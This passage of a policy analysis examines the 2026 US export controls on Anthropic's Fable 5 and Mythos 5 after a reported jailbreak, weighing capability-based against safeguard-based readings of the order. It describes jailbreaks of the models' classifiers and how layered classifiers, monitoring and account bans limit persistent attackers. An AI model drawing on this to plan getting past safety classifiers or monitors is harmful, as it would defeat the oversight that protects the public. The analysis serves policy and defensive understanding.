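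Hoefer's worry about irreversible spread applies most clearly to weights. A developer can end access to a hosted model, but users keep what they have already obtained from it, such as a newly found flaw, a working exploit or a large collection of answers for distillation. This is a reason to act quickly when a safeguard fails, but a weaker reason to keep a control in place for long, since Commerce could reimpose one on a hosted model within a day. A premature control on a hosted model is also easier to correct, because the developer can restore access, as Anthropic did on 1 July.

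### When every supplier can point to another

Anthropic pointed to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI could have pointed to Fable 5. If both arguments succeeded, Commerce could control neither model, even though controlling both might prevent a lot of harm.

Suppose three American companies offer hosted models with which attackers succeed 30%, 28% and 28% of the time, and the best model from anywhere else gives them a 5% success rate. A control on the best American model alone prevents 2 attacks out of 100 attempts. A control on either of the others alone prevents none, because attackers would use the best one anyway. A control on all three prevents 25. Officials who apply the incremental-risk test to one model at a time would control none of them.

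They can fix this by comparing each model with the best substitute that the government cannot restrict. In the example, that substitute is the 5% model, and all three American models fail the test. If the substitute succeeded 28% of the time, controlling all three would prevent only 2 attacks and would burden three times as many companies. The main weakness of the capability-based test is that it would recommend controls in both situations.

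R Street raised a related objection, that the technique the government cited also worked on GPT-5.5 and that a framework based on national security would apply to the whole industry. This is a good criticism of an order that named one company, but Commerce could have answered it by controlling GPT-5.5 as well.

The government soon moved slightly in that direction. According to Mayer Brown, another American developer announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, it was releasing its next models first to a small group of trusted partners. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and describes the limited release as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic. OpenAI called it a "short-term step" and released the models widely in July. GPT-5.5, the substitute that mattered in June, stayed on the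 market throughout.

### Where the substitute is

Commerce can restrict a rival model on American servers as readily as it restricted Fable 5, but it has much less power over a model that a Chinese company hosts in China. It can't order Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, to refuse a customer in Russia, though the Chinese government could. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, many of them in AI, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. While the ministries considered comments, Chinese companies already had to register certain transfers abroad, such as licensing a technology to a foreign firm. ChinaTalk notes that it is unclear what counts as exporting an AI model, and American lawyers had the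 same difficulty with Lutnick's letter.

Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as showing that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now. Even if it did, American officials could not rely on the export restriction, because Beijing would be protecting its own interests and the restriction would not keep any models from hackers who work for the Chinese state.

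Neither government can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Nobody else sees the prompts of hackers who run a copy on their own machines, but Anthropic monitors Fable 5 traffic for attacks. So a control that pushes attackers from a hosted model to a downloaded one may deny them very little and hide them from the company best placed to notice them.

Commercial hosting of an open-weight model is somewhat easier to control than the model's files. The Kimi K3 licence asks some companies that sell access to the model to sign an agreement with Moonshot, its developer. The newsletter Interconnected points out that the agreement gives American officials a transaction to block, through sanctions or a little-used Commerce Department power over dealings with foreign adversaries. Blocking it could keep American cloud companies from offering Kimi K3, but could not stop a cloud company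 elsewhere from offering it or an attacker with enough chips from running it.

A commentator in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, identified three assumptions behind the US government's approach: the labs will comply, the technology will not leak, and nobody will replicate it. Anthropic complied within hours. The third assumption is the weakest, because open-weight models have stayed close behind closed ones.

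### Chokepoints for open-weight models

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage of production or supply that depends on a few companies or items a government can control.

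Computing power is the most obvious input to control. A developer needs thousands of advanced chips to train a leading model, and American export law already restricts their sale to China. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that Chinese developers build their models with smuggled American-designed chips, overseas data centres and distillation from American models. Officials can try to block each of these before a model exists.

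BIS's November 2026 rule deals with the data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how the business grew. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in other countries. Demand fell in China and rose nearby, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

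BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS now treats remote access as a form of diversion that can matter as much as shipping the chips to China.

The licence requirement applies when a data centre provides companies from China or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide that much. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings. An operator that already exceeded the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.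 BIS also added a licence requirement for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted qualifying American companies.

BIS maintains that renting out chips in this way already broke a rule it had issued in October 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "contestable". In its announcement, BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

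In terms of the earlier calculation, the rule may lengthen the time before substitutes catch up, but it does nothing about existing substitutes. Someone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can run it on far fewer than 760 chips, and the rule does not affect a Chinese company that trains its next model on domestic chips. The rule's effects would also appear slowly, as developers finished fewer or weaker models than they otherwise would have.

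Analysts disagree about whether chip controls have this effect. Graylin and Rosenwasser call them "a cautionary tale" because the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed after three years of tightening controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limited Chinese companies' computing resources, but points out that DeepSeek still released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. It attributes this to better use of memory and synthetic data.

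A narrowing gap is weak evidence that the controls did nothing, since it might have narrowed faster without them. Smuggling and chip rental have also let buyers get around the controls, so their full effect has never been tested. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that controls may delay rivals and raise their costs but can no longer determine which country leads in AI. That delay may be enough for a government that mainly wants a few months to repair software.

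Anthropic favours intervening at these earlier stages. In July it proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale copying of models, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful ones, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026). The firm finds the company's cybersecurity concerns credible, but adds that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from limits on its open competitors. Still, its proposals show that it thinks denial can sometimes work.

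Tech Policy Press reports that some in the administration have also suggested export controls and other curbs on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation, and that Nvidia and a new trade group campaigned against the idea. Such a ban would make the models less convenient to get, because American websites and cloud companies would have to obey it. Limits on American open-weight releases would probably achieve less. Just Security argues that they would not slow Chinese developers and would push universities, start-ups and governments that build on open models toward Chinese ones.

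### Whether denial speeds up foreign alternatives

Some critics think the June order will make substitutes better and more popular. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt both American AI companies and the economies that depend on them, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

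Graylin and Rosenwasser list several other reactions. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model any business could download and run regardless of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The American defence contractor Palantir urged customers worldwide to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

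Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this timing was a coincidence. But training a model takes too long for the order to have caused Z.ai or Rio to build theirs. At most, it influenced when they released their models and how they advertised them. More seriously, foreign customers and governments may now put more money into alternatives, which would shorten the delay that any later control could cause.

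The usage figures don't yet show such a shift. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open-weight models account for roughly 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. National Law Review gives the same share for "mid-2026". But Gülen (2026) reported that number in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, using data published on 24 February, more than three months before the order.

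Other counts don't suggest a jump afterwards. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) put the Chinese share at 52% in April, and Minevich's *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (2026) put it at more than 60% in August. These sources may not count the same models, so small differences between their figures mean little. According to Minevich, Chinese models took all five top places on OpenRouter for the first time in July, the month after the order. But Sinolytics links a sharp weekly rise in traffic to free offers, and the low prices of Chinese models had been attracting developers for months.

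OpenRouter is also a flawed measure of the market. It leaves out customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and it counts tokens instead of money. CodeSOTA notes that tokens from premium companies cost 10 to 30 times more. If Chinese models supplied 61% of the tokens and the rest cost twenty times as much per token, the rest would account for over 90% of the spending.

Downloads are a better guide to the spread of open models. Just Security reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The article appeared in August, so most of that year came before the order. Chinese open models were evidently already spreading fast by then. The order may have given foreign buyers another reason to choose them, but later figures are needed to tell whether it did.

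### A capability that only a few hold

Availability was a problem for the June order because so many companies could supply at least part of what Fable 5 did. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about a capability that far fewer companies seem to have (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

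So far neither company has published the attack, so neither can tell the government that its own silence is pointless. Each company's silence is useful only as long as the other also stays silent. An outsider who wants the same attack has to steal it or discover it independently.

Someone will probably discover such a weakness eventually. Two companies separately found such weaknesses within months, though they did not say whether they had found the same ones. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

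Even so, a short delay could help a lot. The newer post-quantum standards, which the US government wants everyone to adopt, do not have these weaknesses, so the secret loses most of its value once people switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now.

Secrecy also harms defenders much less than the loss of Fable 5 did. A bank can replace its encryption without knowing how the attack works, whereas a company that used Fable 5 to find flaws in its software needed that ability.

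This kind of denial is also fragile because a mathematical method can fit in a short document, and a single leak would end the secrecy for good. A customer might also get one of the companies' own models, if it is capable enough, to work out the attack again. Both companies say they are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to prevent this.

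## Was the order aimed at a capability or at a failed safeguard?

The argument against controlling a capability that rivals already offer applies only if the government wants to deny people that capability. If Commerce wanted Anthropic to repair a safeguard, the order could succeed even if hackers could still get the same capability from GPT-5.5.

### The safeguard reading

Fable 5's refusal training and classifiers are meant to keep the public from using the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved users of Mythos 5. On the safeguard reading, officials took Amazon's report as evidence about those safeguards. The flaws the researchers found were ordinary, but Anthropic had designed the safeguards to block requests like theirs, and the next person to bypass them might obtain something much more dangerous.

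The newsletter thezvi, whose author strongly opposed the order, presents this argument fairly. If a bear escapes its cage and eats only a couple of flowers, the zookeeper should still worry about the cage. In this analogy, Anthropic's answer about GPT-5.5 amounts to saying that other animals eat flowers too, which is true but irrelevant to whether the cage is secure.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public account in a post on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* quotes him as saying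 the government asked Anthropic to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model". Sacks wrote that Amodei refused and that the administration "reluctantly" issued the order.

Sacks added that Anthropic had to patch a vulnerability whether it was "big or small", according to the post in *Anthropic 13 June 2026* (2026). If the government shared that view, it had little reason to care what GPT-5.5 could do.

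Sacks also indicated in advance what would end the controls. In a Politico story, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), he said he hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem, the government would lift the control and Fable would return to general release. Roughly this happened seventeen days later. Repairing a classifier does not make the underlying model worse at hacking, so officials who objected only to the model's abilities would have had no reason to accept the repair.

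However, Sacks was relaying what he had come to believe from conversations with people inside and outside government, and he had been publicly attacking Anthropic since at least the previous October. He also argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. That argument depends on the model's power, so even his account is not only about the safeguard.

Other people gave Politico conflicting accounts of the request. Officials said they had urged Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily and work with them on the vulnerabilities. Amodei replied that the problem was a specific bypass, much less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all the guardrails, and asked for more time and information. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A White House official said the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National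 Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". But a person close to Anthropic denied that anyone had asked the company to cooperate, and said it had been given only the 90-minute deadline.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, also describe a demand to fix the jailbreak or remove the models. Even if officials offered that choice, nobody can train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, so Anthropic could meet the deadline only by switching the models off and repairing the safeguard afterwards. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes this as the conservative approach to an export control, which is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Much of the argument on 12 June was about whether Fable 5 should stay on while everyone found out how serious the bypass was.

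### How Commerce relaxed the order

While the controls were in force, British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British people and companies, according to reports that thezvi quotes. The US government refused. An administration official called exempting even a G7 ally "completely illogical" and said the United States was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for all users. Export controls on a capability often treat allies more leniently, as the Biden administration's rule on model weights did, but a faulty classifier is just as faulty when the user is in an allied country.

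Lutnick's letter of 26 June also seems to support the safeguard reading. According to Semafor, he told Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He cited "significant progress" in the talks. Axios reported that he also wrote that Commerce had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", and that he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

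Lutnick presumably meant protections such as the approved list and the vetting behind it. He can't have meant that Anthropic had repaired the classifiers that Amazon's researchers got past, because Mythos 5 runs with its cybersecurity safeguards off. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Wingrove and Metz (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

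Officials controlling a capability might have acted the same way, because licensing usually means approving trusted recipients first. The phrase "appropriate safeguards" is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the order was aimed at a failed safeguard. The letter shows that Commerce would let some foreign people use the full capability without cybersecurity classifiers if it was satisfied with the other protections.

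The end of the controls is better evidence. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based the withdrawal on an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented by" both models. The word "now" suggests the risks had changed since 12 June. Fable 5's abilities had not changed, and GPT-5.5 had been on sale throughout, but by then Anthropic had a new classifier and had made commitments to the government. Officials had also told the company they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns, according to Wingrove and Metz.

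It is hard to tell how much the classifier mattered compared with the commitments. Commerce released Mythos 5 from control on the same day, and the classifier played no part in that release. The German broadcaster DW, citing Reuters, reported that one of the commitments was to look for security risks and address them. All the commitments are promises about how the company will behave, and none sets a level of performance that a safeguard must reach.

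### Evidence against the safeguard reading

Lutnick's letter of 12 June named two models but did not mention a bypass, set a standard for safeguards or explain what Anthropic had to repair. Mayer Brown thinks the order may have targeted the models' offensive outputs, which would make it a control on a capability. Hoefer found it hard to tell which theory of control the government was applying, because officials had made the decision in private and on the basis of disputed facts.

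We can infer little about the letter's purpose from its legal grounds. Lutnick cited a rule about foreign military intelligence, which concerns who might receive the model and how they might use it. But export law had no rule about broken AI safeguards, so even an official who wanted a classifier repaired would have had to cite some other provision that allowed a licence requirement.

The explanation that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress in July fits the capability reading better. When a member asked about Amazon's warning, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model's dissemination, S&P Global reported. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Amazon's finding had reached the administration only a day before Lutnick's letter went out. If the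 evaluation Kessler described took longer than a day, officials had begun it before they knew of the bypass.

The order's coverage of Mythos 5 also fits poorly with the view that the order was aimed at a failed safeguard. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, but Anthropic had deliberately switched off the corresponding safeguards on Mythos 5. thezvi argues that even if the jailbreak was real, there was no reason to include Mythos 5, since doing so stopped Project Glasswing's defensive work and cut off Anthropic's own staff.

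### An older quarrel over Mythos

An earlier dispute may explain why the order covered both models. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises a Washington Post report that Anthropic showed the administration a list of 111 organisations it planned to add to Project Glasswing, then disclosed that about 50 others already had access to Mythos Preview. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China.

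Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, relaying a Wired report, identifies the company as SK Telecom. SK Telecom denied any basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls during that dispute, a couple of weeks before the order. Herrera and Nolan cite the Post's report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. This is the best evidence that the order wasn't aimed only at a failed safeguard, because some officials wanted to control the technology before anyone had told them that its classifiers had failed.

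But the quarrel was also about a safeguard. Anthropic relied on vetting to keep Mythos from people who would misuse it, just as it relied on classifiers for Fable 5. Officials may have believed that both had failed. Tom's Hardware reported another lapse in April, when outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model. If officials thought the vetting had failed, that would have been a reason to include Mythos 5 in the order, though none of those quoted in these accounts gave it.

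In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) attributed the report of Chinese access to a single person. The report probably goes back to the same episode. Nolan later wrote that the group was suspected of having already used Amazon's jailbreak. That would have strongly supported the safeguard reading, but Albergotti's article, as updated on 13 June, says it is unclear how the group gained access. The Verge, as cited in thezvi, traces the story to a brief incident some weeks earlier.

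### Was the order a punishment?

The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months before it learned of the bypass. The company wanted its Pentagon contract to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before. Rozenshtein recounts that when Commerce issued the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated by writing that each passing day showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

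Sacks and a White House official denied any connection between the two disputes. Other people close to the administration told Axios that the problem was Anthropic's attitude. They accused the company of failing to "honor" the executive order on cybersecurity and of dismissing Amazon's report. One source said that if perfect resistance to jailbreaks proved impossible, the answer might simply be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". On this account, officials were reacting to defiance, and neither the model's abilities nor the strength of its classifiers had to be the deciding factor.

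Hostility probably made the order faster and harsher, but hostility alone does not easily explain what the government did before and after it. Officials had approved the list of 111 organisations and had not objected to the release of Fable 5, though both were chances to hurt the company. Commerce lifted its controls after eighteen days, while the Pentagon's designation stayed in place.

### A capability threshold and a safeguard test

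Neither the capability reading nor the safeguard reading fits the whole record.

| | If the order targeted a capability | If it targeted a failed safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Once officials knew what the model could do | After a report of a bypass | The day after Amazon's report, though the NSA had reportedly wanted controls earlier |
| Mythos 5 | Covered | Left out, unless officials also distrusted the vetting of its users | Covered, then restored first for approved users |
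| Comparable models | Similar orders | No order without a reported failure | No similar orders, but OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| Close allies | Possibly exempt | Not exempt | Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one |
| End of the controls | Rivals catch up, or trusted users get licences | Anthropic repairs the safeguard | Commerce withdrew the controls after a new classifier and several promises |

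Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told Bessent that the capabilities of all the frontier models concerned him. Yet the administration acted only against Anthropic, which seems to favour the safeguard reading, because only Anthropic's safeguards were known to have failed.

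But Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that it had found other models could discover the same vulnerabilities "without requiring a bypass". At that point GPT-5.5 had no barrier to get past. A government that acted only on broken barriers would penalise the company that tried to block this work and ignore the company that allowed it, so developers could protect themselves by blocking less. Anyone who thinks the order was aimed at a failed safeguard therefore has to explain why Fable 5 needed a barrier where GPT-5.5 did not, and the obvious explanation is that the model behind Fable 5 was more dangerous.

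The order can be read as aimed at both. On this reading, a model's capability makes it eligible for control, and the government decides whether to impose controls based on the model's safeguards. The official who told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos came close to describing such a policy. The official also said the review was meant to ensure that the government's own national security systems were "hardened enough". That adds a condition, since the government might delay even a model with excellent safeguards until its own defences were ready.

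The mixed reading accounts for most of what happened. Fable 5 was above the bar on 9 June, but officials thought its guardrails were good, so they did not object to its release. Amazon's report changed their minds. Mythos 5 was also above the bar, and it came back when Lutnick was satisfied with the protections around its approved users. GPT-5.5 was below the bar, so officials didn't need to ask how easily someone could get past its safeguards. They were more cautious about GPT-5.6, a stronger model, even though no one had publicly reported a bypass.

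A two-part explanation is easier to fit to events than a simple one, and nobody published the threshold. The UK AI Security Institute's tests had put GPT-5.5 only slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview. If officials thought a gap of that size separated a national security threat from an ordinary product, they needed to show why. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is relevant here if it covers everything the two models can do and not just the results in Amazon's report.

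Five senators were still asking about this in August, after the controls had ended. In a letter that the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) released, they asked how the administration would distinguish "isolated jailbreaks, remediable vulnerabilities, and capabilities that create unacceptable risk". They also asked what law it relied on when it told a developer to modify a model and raised the possibility of an export control. ECRA lets Commerce require a licence, but the senators evidently suspected that officials were using that power to obtain changes to the safeguards.

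### From a narrow bypass to a weak barrier

The safeguard and mixed readings both depend on the inference that, because Amazon's researchers got something commonplace past the safeguard, it might also fail to stop something dangerous. The more often good safeguards let commonplace things through, the weaker this inference is.

Suppose 20 out of 100 barriers are weak, and testers soon find a narrow bypass in 19 of the weak ones. If they also find a bypass in 64 of the 80 strong barriers, then 19 of the 83 bypassed barriers are weak, or 23%. That is barely above the 20% they started with, so finding a bypass is almost no evidence that a barrier is weak. If they find a bypass in only 8 of the strong barriers, then 19 of the 27 bypassed barriers are weak, or 70%.

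The figures are invented, but Anthropic clearly thinks the real world resembles the first case. It wrote on 12 June that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. Testers found no universal jailbreak before the launch, but Anthropic's statement does not give the number of narrow ones they found. That number would help in interpreting Amazon's finding, which Amazon raised with the White House just two days after the public release. Finding a bypass that quickly was to be expected if the testers had already found dozens like it, but it should have worried Anthropic if they had found hardly any.

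A safeguard may block some harmless work as a safety margin. The more it blocks, the more chances people have to find a bypass that unlocks only harmless work, and each such bypass is weaker evidence about how the safeguard handles dangerous requests. But a disguise that works for a harmless request may also work for a dangerous one if the classifier has trouble telling the two apart.

Trying Amazon's technique on difficult code would test the inference directly. thezvi proposed a strict version of this test, in which a tester who didn't know where the flaw was would try the technique on real, unpatched software that Mythos could exploit but weaker models could not. The NSA may have had stronger evidence than Amazon's report, but the officials who spoke of "proof" did not describe it.

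Anthropic also objected that if a narrow jailbreak was enough for a recall, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. Reddie agrees that nobody can currently build a model that is impossible to jailbreak, and thinks that rules that assume otherwise might leave no room for useful frontier models. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials demanded guardrails for Fable 5 that no one could bypass. Anthropic's objection is convincing against that demand.

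The government settled for less, however. It accepted a classifier aimed at one technique, although Anthropic still expected people to find other jailbreaks, and it let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 widely in July. On the mixed reading, a strict standard would also delay only the most capable models, because it would apply only above the capability threshold. Officials could treat a narrow bypass as a reason to retest a safeguard but not as sufficient grounds for a recall.

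Anthropic had a better reply in the same statement. It described its safeguards as a way to make Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. If that is their purpose, GPT-5.5 is relevant even if the order was aimed at a failed safeguard, because the safeguards have not failed if people who bypass them obtain only what GPT-5.5 would have given them anyway. To show this, Anthropic would have to compare GPT-5.5 with the most that the bypass could yield, but it compared GPT-5.5 only with what Amazon's researchers had obtained.

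CAISI's reported verdict on the safeguards also favours Anthropic. CAISI reviewed them before the controls were lifted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, testers in Lutnick's own department did not think the original safeguards were weak. Lutnick could fairly answer that he did not have their results on 12 June and wanted the model off until he did. That would justify a short pause for testing, but he imposed the licence requirement "until further notice" and withdrew it only after Anthropic had built a new classifier.

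## How can a regulator tell whether a safeguard holds?

Officials who restrict a model because its safeguard failed need a way to tell when the safeguard works again. In June, Commerce and Anthropic had no agreed method for this. After the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that developers had no common standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. Since then, independent testers have compared several companies' safeguards, and the industry has drafted two scales for rating jailbreaks.

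### What the classifiers should block

Anthropic expects each layer of its safeguards to fail sometimes, so it combined refusal training, classifiers that send flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and monitoring of stored traffic. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists another option, filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Filtering would probably work poorly against hacking, because a model learns to find software flaws from much of the same material it uses to learn programming.

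A user who gets past one layer may still be stopped by the next. Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information about cyberattacks, chemistry and explosives out of Fable 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) concluded that the restriction on cyberattacks had failed. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had only bypassed the model's refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, and that the separate classifiers had kept working. It added that some of the published answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information that was already publicly available.

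Anthropic was judging its own product, and outsiders can't check its review. But a regulator assessing any claimed jailbreak would, like Anthropic, have to ask which layer failed and whether the model's answer was useful to an attacker.

In July, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The table gives its four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
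|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
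| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, and treat any block as a false alarm |

The search for flaws appears in two rows, and which one applies depends on what other models can do. Anthropic had therefore included the capability's availability in other models in the definition of its safeguard. This definition is hard to apply, because nobody can tell from a request to check some code whether the code contains a flaw that GPT-5.5 would miss. The safety margin is partly a response to that uncertainty.

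Exploits appear only in the high-risk row, with no exception for those that other models can write. By this list, the flaws that Amazon's researchers found were mostly low-risk, but the one exploit demonstration looks like something the classifiers should have blocked. Anthropic has described the whole bypass as minor, which may be fair given the harm it could do but is harder to defend as a description of how well the classifiers worked.

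### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A developer can usually fix a narrow jailbreak without taking the model offline. It trains a classifier to recognise the technique and checks stored traffic for anyone else who used it. A universal jailbreak is more urgent because the same technique works on a whole class of harmful requests. A developer that can't fix one quickly may have to limit the model to verified users or withdraw it.

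CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes a similar range of responses, from a patch to cutting off public access, and recommends that the government match the response to the risk. It also considers how long a bypass keeps working. Some jailbreaks work for a single question, some for a whole conversation, and some for an agent on a long task. A serious cyberattack usually needs the last kind.

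A jailbreak's breadth is an imperfect guide to its danger, because a narrow jailbreak of a very capable model could do more damage than a universal jailbreak of a weak one.

Testing before release usually finds some jailbreaks. In January 2026, testers attacked one of Anthropic's defences for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but they did find narrower ones. CNAS, citing Fable 5's system card, reports that the UK's AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. CNAS does not call this jailbreak universal, so it need not contradict Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal one. But it does mean that a skilled team had got past the safeguards before launch, which makes Amazon's success two days after the release less surprising.

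No developer can expect to prevent every bypass. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not show how much skill, time or money a bypass takes, which is what a regulator can hope to measure.

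### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic wrote that its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, not all attacks or jailbreaks against Fable 5.

Anthropic did not say how many attempts it made, how much it varied the wording, or how often the old classifier had blocked the same technique. A tester would need about 300 independent attempts without a miss to be 95% confident that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of attempts.

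Even a classifier that really does block 99% of attempts may not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

*1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%*

Ten attempts give the attacker about a 10% chance, and 300 give about 95%. But real attempts differ from this model in several ways.

A classifier's misses are often correlated. Suppose one attacker in a hundred has a wording that always works, and the other 99 have wordings that never do. The classifier still blocks 99% of attempts, but a randomly chosen attacker who repeats the same wording 100 times has a 1% chance of success, instead of the 63% chance they would have if the attempts were independent. The attacker whose wording works, though, gets through every time and can pass it on. A regulator therefore needs to know whether the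 misses are scattered or all come from a few reliable prompts.

Account bans also limit the number of attempts. If each blocked attempt carries a 2% chance that Anthropic closes the account, the attacker has only about a one-in-three chance of getting through before being banned. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes the company's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of all the accounts it banned in that period. The article does not report how many attempts the users made before they were banned, and a banned attacker may be able to open another account.

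The study also suggests that monitoring is getting harder. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so counting techniques is a poor way to identify dangerous attackers. The stage of the attack at which someone used AI was a better indicator.

Some attempts get past a safeguard but produce nothing useful. Anthropic said that in a very small fraction of cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. If only one in ten of the attempts that got through produced something useful, the chance of a useful answer in 100 independent attempts would fall from 63% to about 10%.

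Long attacks give the defender a further advantage. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like the one on AISI's simulated network, and the attacker has a 90% chance of getting each step past the classifiers. The chance that no step is blocked is about 3%. An attacker can retry a blocked step, but each retry gives the monitors more activity to detect.

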